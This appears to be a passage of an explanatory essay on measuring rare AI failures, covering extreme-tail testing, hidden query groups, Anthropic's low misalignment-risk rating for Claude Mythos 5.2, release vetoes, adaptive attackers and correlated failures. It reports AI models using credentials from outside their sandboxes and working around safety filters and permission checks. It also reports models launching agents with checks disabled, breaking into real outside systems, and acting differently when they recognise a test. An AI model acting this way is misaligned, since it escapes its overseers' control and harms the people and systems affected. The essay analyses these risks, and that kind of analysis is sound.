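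Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model's answers exceed some extreme length. The auditor tries 100 random prompts and keeps the ten with the longest answers. The auditor then makes small changes to those ten to produce 100 new prompts, all with answers at least as long as the shortest of the ten, and repeats the process. If, after three rounds, 20 of the current 100 answers exceed the extreme length, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. Random testing would need about 5,000 prompts to find a single case. RareTrap needed as few as 200 evaluations.

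Eshra and colleagues tried the method on ten open models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found severe cases in all of them. But the two behaviours they studied, overlong answers and endless repetition, mainly waste computing power. The method also requires behaviours that come in degrees, as these two do. An auditor can work up from long answers to longer ones, but an AI agent that deletes a company's backups may show no milder behaviour first.

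The random prompts are also artificial, because RareTrap builds them by picking points in another language model's embedding space and taking the nearest words or word fragments. Eshra and colleagues say the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't show how often a failure will happen in real use.

### What the estimates take for granted

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same mix as queries after release. They suggest that a small trial with real users can help, but such a trial can't show how use will change later.

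Hidden groups of queries can make the forecast miss failures even if the mix of queries stays the same. Suppose one query in 50,000 belongs to a type that produces the bad output half the time, and all other queries are safe. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of that type. Its ten highest scores then all come from ordinary queries, so the line through them doesn't reveal a separate cluster. After release, 100,000 queries would include about two of the dangerous type, with a 63% chance of at least one failure. The Gumbel-tail method can forecast the worst queries if they are more extreme versions of the merely bad ones, but a hidden group may have nothing in common with the merely bad ones.

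A measured failure rate can depend heavily on which situations are included. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million records of its models at work, mostly from tests and training. The search found four incidents in which a model had broken into a real outside system, or about one in 120 million records. In AISI's test, the rate of unsanctioned actions was about one in five. The two rates cover different models and somewhat different behaviour. But only 9.2 million of the 481 million records showed enough signs of internet access to warrant a closer look, and in most of the rest the model probably had no chance to attack anyone. The lower rate reflects how rarely the models had the opportunity more than what they would do if they had it.

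All three estimation methods also require someone to define the bad behaviour first, as a forbidden sentence, a judge's definition of harm or a scale of severity. Even with a definition, a search can miss failures if it leaves out relevant records. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 records in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search left out a set of records in which models also had access, so Anthropic did not find an incident from January 2026 until August.

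Finally, a model has to behave in use as it does in tests. A general model may not, because it can often detect from the wording of a task that the task is an evaluation. A diagnostic model receives the same kind of X-ray in both settings.

### The "low" rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's most recent risk assessment depends heavily on this last assumption. On 9 November 2026, the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic rates the risk of high-stakes harm from *misalignment* as low. A misaligned model acts in ways its developers did not intend and would not accept.

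*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, about the same rate as Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model (3.3%), and far below Mythos 5 (39%).

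A model that breaks its limits in 3% of tests can still get a low risk rating because the rating is for catastrophic risk, and most misbehaviour doesn't lead to catastrophe. The assessment of Mythos 5.2 updates a longer argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. That argument divides misalignment into three kinds and covers how likely each is to exist, how much harm it would do, and whether safeguards would stop that harm.

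| Kind of misalignment | Does the model have it? | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some situations | No separate rating | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |

The sandbox failures belong in the first row because Anthropic already knows about them and can watch for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version gives examples of such failures. Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rarely started other AI agents with the checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the answers that Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing its own aim. That rate could still mean up to 100 cases per million answers,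 so the low rating depends on the cases being mild.

The whole argument also depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. If that claim is wrong, the other ratings are less reliable, because a model that could hide its behaviour might pass the alignment tests and get past the safeguards.

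Hidden groups correspond to the second row, misalignment that appears only in some situations. One limitation of the report, according to Anthropic, is that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

For the third row, it gives four reasons to think severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can support "very unlikely" if they are at least partly independent. Combining them would add much less if the same blind spot affected all four.

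Failures have already raised Anthropic's risk rating, but it took break-ins at real organizations to raise it one step. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the overall risk from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to be very low, though higher than for previous models. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it considered tolerable at that level of capability but not for much stronger models. By September it had raised the rating to low, citing greater uncertainty after the break-ins, which happened during cybersecurity tests.

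Signs that a model recognizes tests are harder to interpret. Anthropic had an investigator review records of its behavioural tests, using tools for reading the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the records, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour.

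The damage would be modest if the model merely behaved better in the 43% and the other tests were a fair sample of real use. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the developer could count only 570, and the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.53% instead of 0.3%. But the other tests may not be a fair sample. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of records overall, and much more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with little supervision. Developers most need to know how a model really behaves in those scenarios.

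A model can also behave worse because it thinks it is being tested. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the AISI incident in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because the people in the original incident were real.

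The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating that the risk is low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that such assessments are ultimately a "function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then makes a judgement. He thinks these judgements are usually good, but he disagrees with the one about how far the model could speed up AI research.

A "low" risk rating is of limited use to anyone considering a veto, because it could mean either a 1% or a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and the expected loss from the first is a thousand times that from the second. The rating gives a developer a reason to proceed or to stop, but it can't show that a model's risk is below a numerical limit.

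### Whether a veto would forbid every release

Nobody can show that a catastrophe has a probability of zero. A rule requiring such proof would forbid every model, and probably search engines and chemistry textbooks too. The expected-loss argument has a similar weakness if people may make up the probability. Someone with no measurement can suggest one in a million, multiply it by a large enough harm, and get an expected loss that outweighs any benefit.

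The same arithmetic can count against withholding a model. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known security vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had found. If defenders don't get the model, some flaws will stay open for attackers who find them by other means, and one of those flaws might lead to a disaster. A rule against every option with an unmeasured chance of catastrophe would therefore forbid both releasing the model and withholding it.

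Supporters can reply that the veto should apply only to harms above a stated size. For smaller harms, a developer would weigh benefits against losses as usual, so an AI that writes bad poems or occasionally gives wrong tax advice would need no special proof of safety. The rule would also have to state an acceptable probability, above zero, for the larger harms.

This answers the objection that the veto would forbid everything, but the developer would still find it very difficult to prove that a model the veto does cover is safe enough. Suppose the rule applies to disasters that kill at least 10,000 people, and allows a one-in-10,000 chance of such a disaster in a year when the model answers a billion queries a day. The chance per query must then be below about one in 3.7 quadrillion. Testers who also ran a billion queries a day would need about 30,000 years without a failure to show that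 the chance is this low. Extrapolating from the worst queries would shorten the testing, but a forecast over so many powers of ten would be little more than a guess.

The evidence would therefore have to be of another kind, such as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model doesn't know enough to help anyone make a weapon, it can't give that help, however many times people ask. Anthropic uses this approach for biology and chemistry. It judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It released Fable 5.1 to the public with safeguards suited to the first of these risks. Testing what a model can do is much easier than testing what it will do once in a quadrillion queries, provided the model doesn't deliberately underperform. Anthropic also checks for this,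 and says its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances.

This kind of evidence becomes unavailable as models improve. Once a model can cause harm above the threshold, the developer has to show that safeguards will hold or that the model won't misbehave, and rare failures matter again in both cases.

A veto can also be narrower than a ban on the whole model. Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out*, reports that Anthropic first worried about releasing a Mythos model at all because of its hacking skills. In June 2026 it released Mythos 5 for security researchers and Fable 5, with safeguards, for everyone else, so most people can use the model without its dangerous skills. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a new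 monitor for them.

Narrow vetoes also hinder legitimate users. Fable 5.2's filters, for example, block most biology research tasks and pass them to an older model. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it says the protection is just as strong. If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

A veto on release may also come too late. In its August report, Anthropic considers catastrophic misalignment through outside customers' use unlikely compared with catastrophic misalignment through the company's own use, which begins before release. A rule meant to prevent such a catastrophe would have to apply from the first day the developer's own staff use the model.

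### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Some users of general models deliberately look for queries that make them fail, which patients don't do with a diagnostic model. If a request gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, an ordinary user will probably never see one, but an attacker who repeats it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. If a different wording raises the rate to one in 100, the attacker needs only 100 attempts for about the same chance, and can then post the wording online for others to use.

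When attackers adapt, the probability of failure rises as they learn, so it is no longer a fixed property of the model and its users. Jones and colleagues tested misuse only by attackers who don't adapt, and their forecasts can't account for someone who reads the model's refusals and adjusts the next query.

Copies of a model are also more likely than doctors to fail together. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI agent. If each copy has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of doing something destructive on any day, there will be about ten incidents a day, and the company will notice almost immediately. Now suppose instead that the copies share a flaw, and each day there is a one-in-1,000 chance that something triggers it in all of them. The average is still ten incidents a day, but they happen 10,000 at a time, and there is a 90% chance that the first 100 days pass without any.

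In a hospital, 10,000 wrong diagnoses in one day would do roughly as much harm as 10,000 spread over three years, except that the longer period would leave more time to notice and correct them. Ten thousand simultaneous attacks on computer systems could do far more harm than the same number spread over time, because nobody could respond to them all. The usual 63% calculation omits this difference because it assumes that failures are independent. If failures come from shared flaws, the chance of having any is lower for the same expected number, but many more happen together when they do occur.

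The hospital also had an obvious baseline in its doctors' error rate. Nobody has a similar figure for how often catastrophes would happen without a new general model. Comparing the new model with the developer's previous model, a rival's model, or human experts could give three different answers.

Anthropic's August report considers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, which is how much they add given that other developers exist. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, approves of giving both. If a rival already offers an equally dangerous model to the public, releasing another may add little risk, even though the absolute risk is high. But if every developer used that argument, the world would end up with several dangerous models, each of which had added only a little risk. A limit on absolute risk avoids this problem, but it could lead a developer to withhold a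 model that is safer than the one the public is using.
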